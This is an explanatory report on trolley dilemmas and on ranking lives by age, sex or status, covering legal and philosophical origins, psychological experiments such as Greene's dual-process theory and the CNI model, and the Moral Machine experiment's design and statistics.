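# Trolley dilemmas and ranking lives by age, sex or social contribution: the experimental evidence, the ethics and self-driving cars

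## What are trolley dilemmas, and what does it mean to rank lives?

A trolley dilemma is a choice in which saving some people means harming others or leaving them to die. The name comes from an example in moral philosophy in which a runaway tram, or trolley, is heading for five people, and the only way to save them is to send it down another track, where it will kill one. Philosophers have used such cases since the late 1960s to work out when killing is permissible. Psychologists took them up around 2001 to study how people make moral judgements, and in the past decade the dilemmas have also become a standard way of talking about self-driving cars.

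In the classic trolley cases, the age, sex and profession of the people on the tracks don't matter. To rank lives is to hold that, when not everyone can survive, one person has a stronger claim to rescue than another because of who that person is. Such a ranking might put a child before a pensioner, or a doctor before a homeless person. The inventors of the classic cases were interested in other questions.

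### The lawyers: whom may a court punish?

The oldest of the well-known cases dates from 1915, when the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver whose car can no longer stop in time but can still be steered. There are people straight ahead, to the left and to the right, and none of them can get out of the way. Kohler asked whether a court may punish the driver for swerving and killing A, when B or C would have died had the car gone straight. According to Kirchmair (2023) in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, his answer was "certainly not".

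Hans Welzel, another German criminal lawyer, published a railway version in 1951. A freight wagon breaks loose on a steep mountain line and runs towards a passenger train standing in a small station. A railway official sees that it will kill many people and, at the last minute, diverts it onto the only siding, knowing that it will kill workers unloading another wagon there. Three of the workers die. German law students still learn this as the *Weichenstellerfall*, the switchman case. Reichel, in *Von der Unmöglichkeit rechtskonformen Verhaltens* ("On the impossibility of lawful conduct"), traces it to an earlier jurist, Karl Engisch.

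Both men wanted to know how a court should treat the person who acted. German criminal lawyers ask separately whether the act was unlawful and whether the person who did it deserves blame. On the prevailing view, the official acts unlawfully, because nobody may weigh one life against others, but may still go unpunished. Welzel himself did not think the official culpable and, according to a footnote in Kirchmair, even thought the official was ethically required to divert the wagon. Kirchmair warns against applying these cases to self-driving cars because a judge assesses, after the event, one person who had a moment to react, while a legislator decides in advance what every car will do. Even if the driver goes unpunished, it does not follow that a car should steer the same way.

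### The philosophers: why is one killing permissible and another not?

In a paper on abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the Oxford philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) examined a principle that Catholic writers used to separate permissible from impermissible operations on pregnant women. The doctrine of double effect says that one may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that one may never aim at, either for its own sake or as a means. Foot tested the doctrine with two cases. In the first, rioters will kill five hostages unless the authorities find a culprit for some crime, and a judge can save the five only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the second, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, to another, where one man is working. In both cases, one person would die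 instead of five. Foot asked why we say "without hesitation" that the driver should steer for the one man, when most of us find the judge's plan appalling.

The doctrine of double effect offers an answer, which is that the judge intends a death and the driver does not. If the man on the narrow track found a foothold in the tunnel wall and survived, the driver would be relieved, whereas the judge's plan requires his victim to die. Foot had once thought this conclusive, but by 1967 she preferred to explain the difference by two kinds of duty, a negative duty not to injure people and a positive duty to help them. The driver will injure someone whichever way he steers, so he has one negative duty against another and should do the least injury he can. The judge has to injure one man to help others, and the duty to help is generally weaker than the duty not to injure.

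The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the puzzle in 1976. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, objected to Foot's account by changing who acts. In her version, the switch case, the driver of a runaway trolley has fainted, and a passer-by can throw a switch to divert it from five people onto a track where it will kill one. If the passer-by does nothing, she lets five people die, whereas if she throws the switch, she kills one. Like Foot's judge, she has a negative duty not to kill and a positive duty to save, so on Foot's account she ought to do nothing, but Thomson thought she may throw the switch.

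Thomson contrasted this with two other cases. In one, a surgeon could save five patients by cutting up a healthy young man for his organs. In the other, the footbridge case, which she had first described in 1976, a trolley is running towards five workmen. You are standing on a bridge above the line next to a very heavy man, whose body would stop the trolley, and you can save the five only by pushing him into its path. Everybody she asked said that you may not push him. Thomson used "the trolley problem" to mean the problem of explaining why the verdicts differ. In *The Trolley Problem*, a later collection of essays, Lillehammer points out that the problem arises only from comparing two cases with the same death toll and opposite verdicts.

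Thomson doubted that using the man as a mere means was enough to explain why pushing him seems worse than turning the trolley. In one variant, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because the one man's body is in the way. Without him there, turning the trolley would save no one, so the bystander uses him just as the surgeon uses the young man. Yet Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference.

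Thomson proposed that the bystander may turn the trolley because two conditions are met. The bystander makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, and turning the trolley would wrong nobody if it somehow missed that person. Shoving a man off a bridge, however, infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt. Thomson held that saving more people is never enough by itself to justify infringing someone's right to life.

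She was disputing utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's well-being, counting each person's equally. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they would have better consequences. A strict utilitarian sees no basic difference between the switch and the bridge, so psychologists came to call people "utilitarian" when they accept both killings. The label is loose, because someone can approve of throwing a switch without holding any general theory. Guy Kahane and Jim Everett argue in a chapter of Lillehammer's volume that some of these answers have only a tenuous relation to utilitarianism. "Sacrificial judgement" is a safer name for the judgement that harming one person to save more is acceptable.

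Foot and Thomson took the verdicts more or less as given and looked for the principle behind them. They were not asking what to do about runaway trams or how to programme a machine. Ladd (2021), in *Voitures autonomes, dilemmes moraux et éclipse du politique*, denies that Foot's tram is strictly speaking a dilemma, and this has some merit, since Foot thought it obvious which way to steer. Kirchmair describes how researchers later began to put trolley cases to the public to find out which answer is right, most visibly in the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which over two million people judged whom a self-driving car should spare.

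### Whether numbers count, and whether it matters who the people are

Foot's paper contains another case, less famous than the tram. A patient needs a massive dose of a scarce drug to survive, and then five others arrive, each of whom could live on a fifth of it. Foot took it for granted that the five should have the drug. Ten years later Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denied that their greater number is any reason to prefer them. He named the one patient David and proposed tossing a coin. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, explains that philosophers have usually seen two options: either numbers matter and we should save the five, or they do not and we should give each person an equal chance. Lawlor himself thinks we don't have to choose between these two positions. Unlike the trolley case, the drug case doesn't require anyone to harm one person in order to save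 the others. Thomson was careful to say that Taurek was asking whom we may choose to save, not whether we may harm one person to keep five from harm.

Taurek doubts that numbers should count, but his doubt doesn't support the idea that David's claim grows stronger if he is young or weaker if he is unemployed. Whether numbers count and whether the victims' characteristics count are separate questions. Someone may think that only numbers matter, and so would save five strangers over one, whoever they are. Someone else may toss Taurek's coin for every such choice, or may hold that one child outweighs two people of eighty. We therefore can't infer from a person's willingness to turn a trolley away from five people and onto one whether they would turn it away from a doctor and onto a homeless man.

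The psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish personal features from structural features. Personal features are facts about who a victim is, such as age, sex, fitness or social status. Structural features are facts about the situation, such as how many people are at risk or whether the car must swerve to spare them. A few facts fit neither category neatly. For example, crossing against a red light is a fact about a pedestrian's conduct rather than identity. People treat it differently from sex or status, which matters later in this report.

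Impartiality here means letting no personal feature, such as age or sex, influence who survives. An impartial person still needs a rule for making the choice, which might be drawing lots, keeping the car on its course or saving the larger group, and impartial people can disagree bitterly over which rule to use.

The chooser's relationship to the people at risk is a separate complication. In a 1905 questionnaire, Frank Chapman Sharp gave undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin a railway case in which the one person on the other line was the switchman's own child. A father who saves his child favours that child, but he need not think that the child's life ranks above other children's.

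### Three grounds for ranking

People can rank lives for different reasons, and a choice between two victims does not by itself show which reason a person had.

One ground for ranking lives is the number of years a person has left to live. On this view, a child of eight has more to lose by dying than a person of eighty. Health matters as well as age, since a gravely ill man of thirty may have fewer years left than a healthy woman of sixty. Utilitarians can readily accept this view, because they count each person's well-being equally but think a longer life can hold more of it.

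Usefulness to others is a different kind of reason to save someone, because it rests on the benefit to other people, such as a doctor's patients. The narrow version concerns a specific task that others urgently need done, as when only one person at a crash can stop the other victims' bleeding. The broad version is social worth, a person's supposed overall value to society. Somebody could accept the narrow version and still find the broad one repugnant.

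The remaining ground for ranking lives is desert, or what people deserve for their past actions. Thomson touches on it briefly. She allowed the bystander to throw the switch only "other things being equal", and she gave an example in which they are not. The five might be Mafia members dressed as workmen, who have tied the one man to the side track hoping that someone will turn the trolley onto him. She did not pursue the idea, as her argument needed victims who gave the bystander no reason to favour one over another.

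These grounds often favor the same person, but they can conflict. A young murderer, for example, has many years left but, on most accounts, little merit. Someone who would spare a doctor may be thinking of future patients or may feel that a life of service has earned something. The case of a retired doctor would separate the two motives, because the service remains but there are no future patients. Sex is different, since being a man or a woman is not in itself a length of life, a contribution or a merit. Someone who would save women first must either rely on one of these grounds, for instance by pointing out that women live longer on average, or appeal to something else, such as a custom of protecting women.

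### What people judge and what is right

"Most people would spare the child" is a descriptive claim about what people judge, which a good enough survey could refute, while "One ought to spare the child" is a normative claim about what is right, which needs an argument. An expert commenting on research of this kind in Science Media Center's *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?* ("Which ethics should autonomous cars follow?") made the same distinction, saying that such a survey can measure moral intuitions but cannot justify ethical norms.

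Moving from what people judge to what ought to be done requires a further premise, and there are at least two candidates. The political premise is that rules binding everybody should take account of what the public will accept. The premise about moral knowledge is that when many people share a judgement after reflection, this is some evidence that the judgement is true. The two are easy to confuse, but a person could accept the first and reject the second. Kirchmair leans towards the political premise. He thinks it would be a mistake to ignore experiments that validly show a strong tendency among laypeople, because cars should be programmed in a way that most people accept, but he insists that much depends on how researchers design the study. Foot and Thomson had found that a small change in the story can reverse the verdict even when the choice is still between five lives and one, and a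 survey with only one version of the story would miss this effect.

Philosophers also start from judgements, usually their own and their colleagues', but they may later abandon them. Thomson argued in 1985 that the bystander may throw the switch, but she later came to deny it. *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, an article that argues against her change of mind, presents it as a return to Foot's solution, which she had once rejected. The psychologist Joshua Greene reports in *Moral Dilemmas and the "Trolley Problem"* that most people still approve of throwing the switch. His report can be accurate even if Thomson's later view is right, because most people could be wrong about what is permissible.

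## When only the numbers differ, whom do people save and why?

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), the largest survey of the classic trolley cases, found that, averaged over countries, 81 per cent of people chose to divert the trolley in the switch case and 51 per cent chose to push the man off the bridge in the footbridge case. In Thomson's loop case, where the trolley stops only because it hits the one person, 72 per cent chose to sacrifice that person. In every country, support for the sacrifice was highest in the switch case and lowest in the footbridge case. Some 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website answered all three scenarios between June 2017 and March 2019, in a "Classic" mode without self-driving cars. The scenarios appeared in random order, and each showed a picture of each of the two outcomes and asked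 what a man in blue should do.

The footbridge figure is the less reliable of the two main ones. People found the website for themselves. Of the roughly 20,000 who filled in an optional questionnaire, three quarters were men, three quarters were under 32 and 73 per cent had been to college. Awad and colleagues point out that acceptance of footbridge-type killings has risen for decades and stands at about 45 to 60 per cent among people born after 1990, so a young sample should be unusually willing to push. In *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, 74.0 per cent of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, said yes to the switch, much as on the website. Only 25.7 per cent said yes to the push, well below the website's figure, so it would be rash to quote any single number as the public's view of pushing.

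### How much culture matters

The cases rank in the same order of approval across countries, but the level of approval varies a good deal. The Max Planck Society's *Sacrifice one person in order to save five?* (2020) reports that 82 per cent of people in Germany would throw the switch and 49 per cent would push, compared with 58 and 32 per cent in China. The difference is not simply between East and West, since 66 per cent would push in Vietnam. Earlier studies had mostly compared China or Japan with the United States. Awad and colleagues found that this exaggerates the gap, because Americans are among the most willing to sacrifice one person in the West, and the Chinese and Japanese are among the least willing in the East.

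Awad and colleagues looked for an explanation in relational mobility, meaning how easily people in a society can form new relationships. More people accept the sacrifice where relational mobility is high, with correlations across countries of 0.67 for the switch, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge. The relationship remained when they controlled for individualism, religiosity and national income. They suggest that people who endorse sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others, and that this does them more harm where lost friends are hard to replace. However, the pattern comes mainly from the Asian countries, and nobody had yet measured relational mobility in all 42 countries.

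Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, asked English and Chinese participants how likely they would be to act, and how many people out of a hundred would find the act acceptable. The Chinese participants said they were less likely to throw the switch, and their two answers differed more. Jiang and Harvey infer that the Chinese participants were more influenced by what others would think. That inference isn't obvious, because participants in both countries thought other people would accept the act more readily than they would perform it themselves.

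Nearly all of these respondents had internet access and a fair amount of schooling. But *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of a horticultural population in Nicaragua, also reports high acceptance of the sacrifice, which is some evidence against the idea that only educated Westerners think this way.

### What makes pushing worse than throwing a switch

In the footbridge case, unlike the switch case, the man's death is the means of saving the five, and the killer has to shove him. To find out which difference matters, psychologists write versions of the story that change one thing at a time. Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser (2006) tested three principles this way: harm by action is worse than harm by omission, harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it. Greene and colleagues (2009) then separated contact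 from what they called personal force, meaning that the agent's own bodily effort kills the victim. Someone who shoves a man with a pole uses personal force without touching him.

In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), Bago, Kovacs and colleagues repeated Greene's experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries. They grouped participants into Western, Southern and Eastern clusters, with the Southern cluster including France and Turkey as well as Mexico and Argentina. Participants rated an act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable), so the results can't be converted into percentages like those of Awad and colleagues.

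One comparison isolates the effect of personal force. A workman with a heavy backpack is standing on the footbridge, and a bystander can make him fall in front of the trolley either by opening a trapdoor with a switch or by pushing him with a pole. In both versions, the workman's death is the means of saving the others. Participants rated pushing with the pole lower than using the switch, by 0.59 points in the Western cluster, 0.85 in the Eastern and 1.10 in the Southern. Whether the bystander pushed with the pole or with his bare hands made no detectable difference to the ratings.

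Bago and colleagues compared the trapdoor with the ordinary switch case to isolate the effect of using the man as a means. Joe flips a switch in both cases, but in the trapdoor case he saves the five by putting the man's body in the trolley's way. Acceptability was lower in the trapdoor case, by about one and a half points in the Western and Southern clusters and by one point in the Eastern. So the distinction behind the doctrine of double effect influences people who have never heard of it, and personal force has a separate influence.

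Bago and colleagues still had to test whether the two features, using force and using someone as a means, make each other worse. They needed a case that involved force but used nobody as a means. In the story printed in the supplement to *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Joe must run across a narrow footbridge to reach the switch, and on the way he collides with a workman, who falls to his death beside the track.

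| Case | Is the one death the means of saving the five? | Does Joe use personal force? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | No |
| Loop | Yes | No |
| Collision on the way to the switch | No | Yes |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes |

In Western countries, force lowered the ratings more when the victim was also used as a means. The evidence for this was inconclusive in the Eastern cluster, and in the Southern cluster it depended on which participants the researchers included. They had excluded 80.6 per cent of the sample from the main analysis, mostly because over half of all participants already knew dilemmas of this kind. The separate effects of force and of using someone as a means remained when everybody was included.

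Joe kills by doing something in all of these versions, so they can't show whether people judge acting differently from failing to act. Many other experiments have found that people often judge a harm worse when someone causes it by acting than when the same harm results from doing nothing, a tendency called omission bias. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, stress that this bias makes answers to the ordinary trolley dilemma much harder to interpret, because refusing to kill always also means doing nothing.

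### Greene's dual-process account

Greene argues that a shove matters so much, even when the death toll is the same, because the footbridge and switch cases set off different kinds of thinking. In 2001 he and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered dilemmas sorted beforehand into "personal" ones, such as the footbridge, and "impersonal" ones, such as the switch. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) reviews the results in detail. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in regions that neuroscientists then associated with emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex. Impersonal dilemmas produced more activity in regions known from tests of working memory. People also took markedly longer to call a personal killing "appropriate" than to give any other answer. Greene's team compared this to the Stroop effect, the delay when people name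 the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

This led to the dual-process account, which holds that a fast emotional reaction makes people reluctant to push, while slower reasoning counts the lives and favours pushing. Anyone who approves of the push must therefore override the emotional reaction. *Moral judgment as information processing* quotes a statement of the theory that attributes judgements favouring the greater good to "controlled cognitive processes that look more like moral reasoning". As the theory predicts, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which dulls social emotion, approve of pushing more often than other people do. Some experiments also found that a distracting mental task slows judgements in favour of sacrifice but not refusals.

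Two sets of experiments count against the theory that approving of the sacrifice takes effort, which predicts that hurried or distracted people will approve of it less often. In the 2016 experiments in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, the 543 people who answered under time pressure made the sacrificial judgement in 48.6 per cent of dilemmas, compared with 45.3 per cent for the 559 who had to wait. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the prediction. Burdening people with a second task made no significant difference either. The 2025 experiments in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* are a bigger problem for the theory, because a heavy mental load made people more likely to choose the sacrifice if it required action, and had no effect if it required only inaction.

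The brain scans are weaker evidence than they look. The 2001 study compared one set of stories with another, and Quinlan and Cohen note that it found no difference in brain activity between people who accepted the killing and people who refused. A follow-up by the same group compared the answers and found more activity in a region linked to cognitive control when people accepted a personal killing. But activity in an area associated with emotion also predicted acceptance, which Greene's group conceded was a problem for any simple split between thinking and feeling. It is also hard to infer a mental process from an active brain region, because these regions take part in many different tasks.

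Some of the "personal" dilemmas were also unlike the footbridge. *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* reports that 18 lay judges rated how intuitive the possible answers to nine of them were. The judges found neither answer intuitive in three of the dilemmas, and in one they found it intuitive to maximise the benefit. Quinlan and Cohen make a more radical objection. They say researchers label every "yes" as utilitarian reasoning and every "no" as emotional or rule-based, and then treat the labelled answers as support for the theory the labels came from. An even split could mean that half the sample reasoned one way and half the other, or that everyone answered at random.

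*On the Wrong Track*, published in 2012, separates two claims that are often made together, and later evidence supports the distinction. There is fairly good evidence that emotion is involved when people refuse to push, but much less that people who would push have reasoned harder. They may simply have felt less, as *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* suggests.

### Separating three reasons for an answer

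Gawronski and Ng illustrate the same ambiguity with psychopathy. People who score high on it are more willing to sacrifice one person for five, probably because killing bothers them less rather than because they care more about the general welfare. An ordinary trolley question cannot separate these explanations, because a "yes" both saves more people and breaks the rule against killing.

A refusal to push is ambiguous too. Gawronski and Ng imagine a man who is about to fall off the bridge by accident into the trolley's path, where his body would save the five. You could rescue him by grabbing his arm. Someone who refuses to push out of respect for human life ought to grab his arm, while someone who merely dislikes getting involved will neither push nor grab.

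The CNI model is a statistical method for telling these people apart. It measures sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Researchers write each story in four versions. In one story, you run a hospital in a developing country, and a student volunteer has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, the only drug that will stop the virus from spreading would kill her, so a norm forbids you to give it. In the other two, she will die unless you take her out of quarantine and send her home for treatment, so a norm requires you to act. In one version of each pair, the virus kills children and old people, and in the other it only causes stomach cramps. This difference decides whether acting does more good than harm.

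The model treats an answer as the end of a short chain of chances:

1. With probability C, the consequences settle the answer, and the person picks whatever does more good.
2. If they do not, which has probability 1 − C, the norm settles it with probability N.
3. If neither settles it, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

C and N range from 0 (no sensitivity) to 1. A value of I above 0.5 means a leaning towards inaction, and a value below 0.5 means a leaning towards action.

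The version with the lethal drug and the deadly virus has the structure of a trolley dilemma, since a norm forbids an act that would do more good than harm. A person can arrive at inaction there by two routes. Either the consequences fail to settle the matter and the norm does, or both fail and the person falls back on doing nothing. Hence:

p(inaction) = (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I

For someone with C = 0.25, N = 0.60 and I = 0.55, the first route has probability 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45, and the second has probability 0.75 × 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.165. The total is 0.615, so this person withholds the drug about six times in ten.

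We can learn little about the person from that number alone. Someone who doesn't care about the norm (N = 0), cares slightly less about consequences than the first person (C = 0.18) and strongly prefers not to act (I = 0.75) would also refuse with probability 0.82 × 0.75 = 0.615. The other three versions are meant to tell these two people apart. The model predicts the following for the first person.

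| Version | Consequences favour | Norm favours | Probability of inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal drug, deadly virus | acting | not acting | 0.615 |
| Lethal drug, virus causes cramps | not acting | not acting | 0.25 + 0.615 = 0.865 |
| Sending her home, virus causes cramps | acting | acting | 0.165 |
| Sending her home, deadly virus | not acting | acting | 0.25 + 0.165 = 0.415 |

One can now calculate C, N and I from a person's answers. Only the consequences change between the first two rows, so the difference of 0.25 is C. Only the norm changes between the first and third rows, so the difference of 0.45 is (1 − C)N, which makes N 0.60. The third row is (1 − C)(1 − N)I, or 0.30 × I, which makes I 0.55. Real answers are noisy, so researchers look for the three values that best fit all four rows.

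Gawronski and Ng reanalysed data from 702 Polish participants who had answered both the CNI questions and the two trolley cases. Sensitivity to consequences was more closely tied to answers on the switch case, while sensitivity to norms was more closely tied to answers on the footbridge case. A preference for inaction predicted refusal only on the footbridge. That would help to explain why fewer people push. The explanation does not depend on any claim about emotion or reasoning, because the three CNI scores describe patterns in people's answers, not the mental processes behind them.

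The model also picks up an effect of wording that ordinary trolley studies tend to miss. When researchers ask "would you do it?" instead of "is it acceptable?", people pay less heed to norms and lean more towards inaction. In a trolley dilemma these shifts pull in opposite directions and can cancel out. (Neither wording shows what people do when the stakes are real.)

C and N are fairly stable traits. When people were tested twice, a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N. The correlation for I was only 0.41, so a person's measured preference for inaction is less reliable. Quinlan and Cohen's more basic objection is that the model assumes people never make mistakes when they decide by consequences. If someone tries to save the most people but misjudges which option does so, the model will underestimate how much consequences mattered to them.

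### Is accepting the sacrifice a sign of impartial concern?

The principle that leads utilitarians to approve of pushing the man also requires them to give up much of their own money and comfort. Kahane, Everett and three colleagues (2015) argued that when people in these studies accept sacrificing someone, their judgements mostly "do not reflect impartial concern for the greater good". Kahane later proposed measuring two attitudes separately. Instrumental harm is the willingness to hurt some people to help more. Impartial beneficence is the belief that we owe as much to strangers as to those close to us and should make real sacrifices for them. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale has questions on both, such as whether one may torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds, and whether we ought to give a kidney to somebody who needs one.

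Bago and colleagues included this scale in their survey, and the result favours Kahane. Ratings of the trolley and speedboat killings correlated with instrumental harm at 0.40 to 0.45, but with impartial beneficence at only 0.05 to 0.20. The correlation with instrumental harm is not very surprising, since some of the questions measuring it nearly restate the dilemma. The result for impartial beneficence is more informative, because even a correlation of 0.20 means that it accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in people's ratings.

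Paul Conway, Greene and two colleagues (2018) replied that sacrificial judgements do reflect concern for the greater good when measured properly. They used process dissociation, a forerunner of the CNI model, to estimate people's concern for outcomes separately from their aversion to causing harm. A single yes-or-no question can't distinguish people who would push because killing hardly troubles them from people who hate the idea but think five deaths worse. Mixing the two groups can obscure any link between sacrificial judgements and moral concern in the second group. Conway's team also drew on the judgements of philosophers, some of whom accept utilitarianism as a theory.

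The reply explains why the correlation with impartial beneficence might be low, but a plain "yes" remains just as hard to interpret. Kahane's objection to the usual reading of the big surveys therefore still holds. Although 81 per cent would throw the switch, that doesn't show that they all think every life counts the same.

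## What did the Moral Machine experiment measure and find?

The trolley surveys cannot show whether people value all lives equally, because they don't specify the age, sex or job of anyone on the tracks. The Moral Machine, the website whose "Classic" mode supplied the 42-country trolley survey, includes these details in its main mode. There, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and visitors choose which of two groups it should kill. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million of these choices, made by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories between June 2016 and December 2017. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

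### How the dilemmas worked

A session consisted of 13 dilemmas, each shown as two pictures. In one, the car stayed on course and killed one group; in the other, it swerved and killed the other group. Visitors answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on the outcome they preferred. They had no option to treat the two groups alike, a restriction that critics later attacked.

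Each group had between one and five members, drawn from 20 characters: a man, a woman, a boy, a girl, a baby in a pushchair, a pregnant woman, an elderly man and woman, a large man and woman, a male and female athlete, executive and doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Twelve of the 13 dilemmas tested six contrasts, two dilemmas for each, and the other combined characters at random. In the dilemmas about sex, every female character faced her male counterpart, so a female doctor could face a male doctor but not a homeless man. In the dilemmas about age, each younger character faced an older one of the same sex. A girl could face a woman or an elderly woman, and a woman could face an elderly woman, so "young" in the results means "younger". The contrasts for fitness (large people, ordinary adults and athletes) worked the same way, and in the dilemmas about species pets faced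 humans.

In the dilemmas about numbers, the larger group contained a copy of everybody in the smaller group, plus one to four others. A visitor might have to choose between a boy on one side and a boy with two doctors on the other. The extra characters could also include a criminal or a cat. Visitors never had to choose between five pensioners and one child in these dilemmas, so their strong preference for saving more lives doesn't show how they would trade numbers against age.

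To build the sixth contrast, the team sorted nine characters by what they called perceived social value, with the homeless person and the criminal at the bottom, the ordinary man and woman in the middle, and the pregnant woman, the executives and the doctors at the top. They explain in a footnote that the levels reflect how people widely see these characters and that they do not endorse valuing some humans above others. The levels mix usefulness to others (the doctors) with what someone deserves (the criminal), and people may spare the pregnant woman for the sake of her child. For the published result on "social status", Awad and colleagues therefore compared only executives with homeless people. The result includes no doctors, though it is often taken to be about them. Elsewhere in the supplement, the team say only that they dropped every dilemma containing a doctor, a pregnant woman or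 a criminal, which would leave in some pairs of an executive and an ordinary adult.

Three other facts also varied at random in every dilemma: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether the people at risk were all pedestrians or one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing with or against the signal. Together with the six contrasts, they make nine factors and about 26 million possible dilemmas. The random variation allows the effect of each factor to be separated from the others. For example, young characters were no more likely than old ones to be in the car or to be crossing legally, so neither fact could explain why visitors spared the young more often, if they did.

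The dilemmas involved no uncertainty. Visitors knew that a figure was a child and that the child would die. Awad and colleagues call this technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. The experiment therefore measured whom people would save when they knew all the facts, but not what they would want a car to do when it had probably, but not certainly, detected a child.

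### The nine effects

The results come as average marginal component effects, or AMCEs. An AMCE is the average change in the probability of being spared when one feature of a victim changes and the others vary at random. For age, it is:

AMCE = P(spared, if younger) − P(spared, if older)

The value can run from −1 to 1, as Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*. Zero means the feature makes no systematic difference, and a negative value means people favour the opposite group. Political scientists adopted the method, called conjoint analysis, to study how voters weigh a candidate's many traits at once.

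Awad and colleagues give numbers for only two of the nine worldwide values, 0.49 for age and 0.06 for staying on course, and show the others as bars. The table lists the nine preferences in the order of the bars, so the first two values are above 0.49, and the values from crossing legally down to pedestrians are between 0.49 and 0.06. The last column gives a rough estimate of how far countries differ, taken mostly from the scales of a plot in the supplement.

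| Preference, strongest first | Worldwide AMCE | Rough spread across countries |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | above 0.49 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| More characters over fewer | above 0.49 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Crossing legally over illegally | below 0.49 | 0.25 to 0.45 |
| Higher status over lower | below 0.49 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Fit over large | below 0.49 | 0.05 to 0.25 |
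| Female over male | below 0.49 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | below 0.49 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 0 to 0.1 |

The team also used the random dilemmas to compare single characters with an ordinary adult. The baby ranked first, followed by the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, and the criminal ranked below the dog. A girl was 15 percentage points more likely to be spared than an adult, and a cat was 16 points less likely.

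A girl gains only 0.15, while age has an effect of 0.49, for two reasons. The girl is compared with an adult rather than with an older opponent. Also, a random dilemma can put any mixture of up to five characters on the opposite side, so differences in number, species and other attributes affect the choice as well as her age. The size of an AMCE therefore depends on which dilemmas people saw as well as on how much they care about the attribute.

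### From 0.49 to three times in four

In the dilemmas about age, a younger group always faced an older one, and exactly one of the two survived. If the younger group survives with probability p, the older group survives with probability 1 − p. Hence:

p − (1 − p) = 0.49

2p = 1.49

p = 0.745

Visitors spared the younger group about 74.5 per cent of the time and the older group about 25.5 per cent. The 0.49 is the difference between those two rates. It is not the share of choices that favoured the young, and it does not mean that a young life counts for 49 per cent more than an old one.

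This conversion works only because the designers always made the two groups differ in the attribute being tested. Suppose that in half of the dilemmas about age both groups had been equally old. In those dilemmas each group would survive half the time on average, whatever visitors thought about age. Across all the age dilemmas, the chance of survival would then be (0.745 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6225 for a younger group and (0.255 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.3775 for an older one. The AMCE would fall to 0.245 even though visitors' preferences had not changed.

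The team later added some dilemmas of this kind but left them out of the main results. According to the supplement, giving them equal weight would halve the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species, leave the effect of numbers unchanged, and increase the effects of crossing legally, being a pedestrian and staying on course. Awad and colleagues thought this would make the comparison between the nine factors unfair. But the original design is biased the other way, because it measured the preference for staying on course almost entirely in dilemmas where the two groups differed in some striking way. A visitor with no reason to favour either group might care much more about whether the car swerves. With the extra dilemmas included, age would probably rank below crossing legally, so the ranking of the nine factors is less certain than the direction of each effect.

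### What the average hides

Very different populations could produce an average of 74.5 per cent. Everyone might lean towards the young and spare them about three times in four, depending on the rest of the scene. Or 49 per cent of people might always spare the young while the other 51 per cent ignore age, either choosing at random or following another rule, such as always keeping the car on course. That rule spares the young in half of the dilemmas, because the software decided at random which group was in the way. The young would then survive in 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.745 of cases. A third possibility is that 74.5 per cent always spare the young and 25.5 per cent always spare the old.

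The AMCE is 0.49 in all three populations, but they would disagree about policy in different ways. In the first, nearly everyone might accept a rule that favours children. In the second, half the public might want age ignored, and in the third, a quarter would want the opposite rule.

Each session contained two dilemmas about age, so each person's answers could help to distinguish the populations. The table shows how often the same person would give each pair of answers, assuming that the two answers are independent in the first population.

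| Imagined population | Spares the young twice | Once each | Spares the old twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody spares the young with probability 0.745 | 55.5% | 38.0% | 6.5% |
| 49% always spare the young, 51% ignore age | 61.7% | 25.5% | 12.8% |
| 74.5% always spare the young, 25.5% always the old | 74.5% | 0% | 25.5% |

The published data include individual answers, so an analyst could make this comparison, but nobody can recover it from the average.

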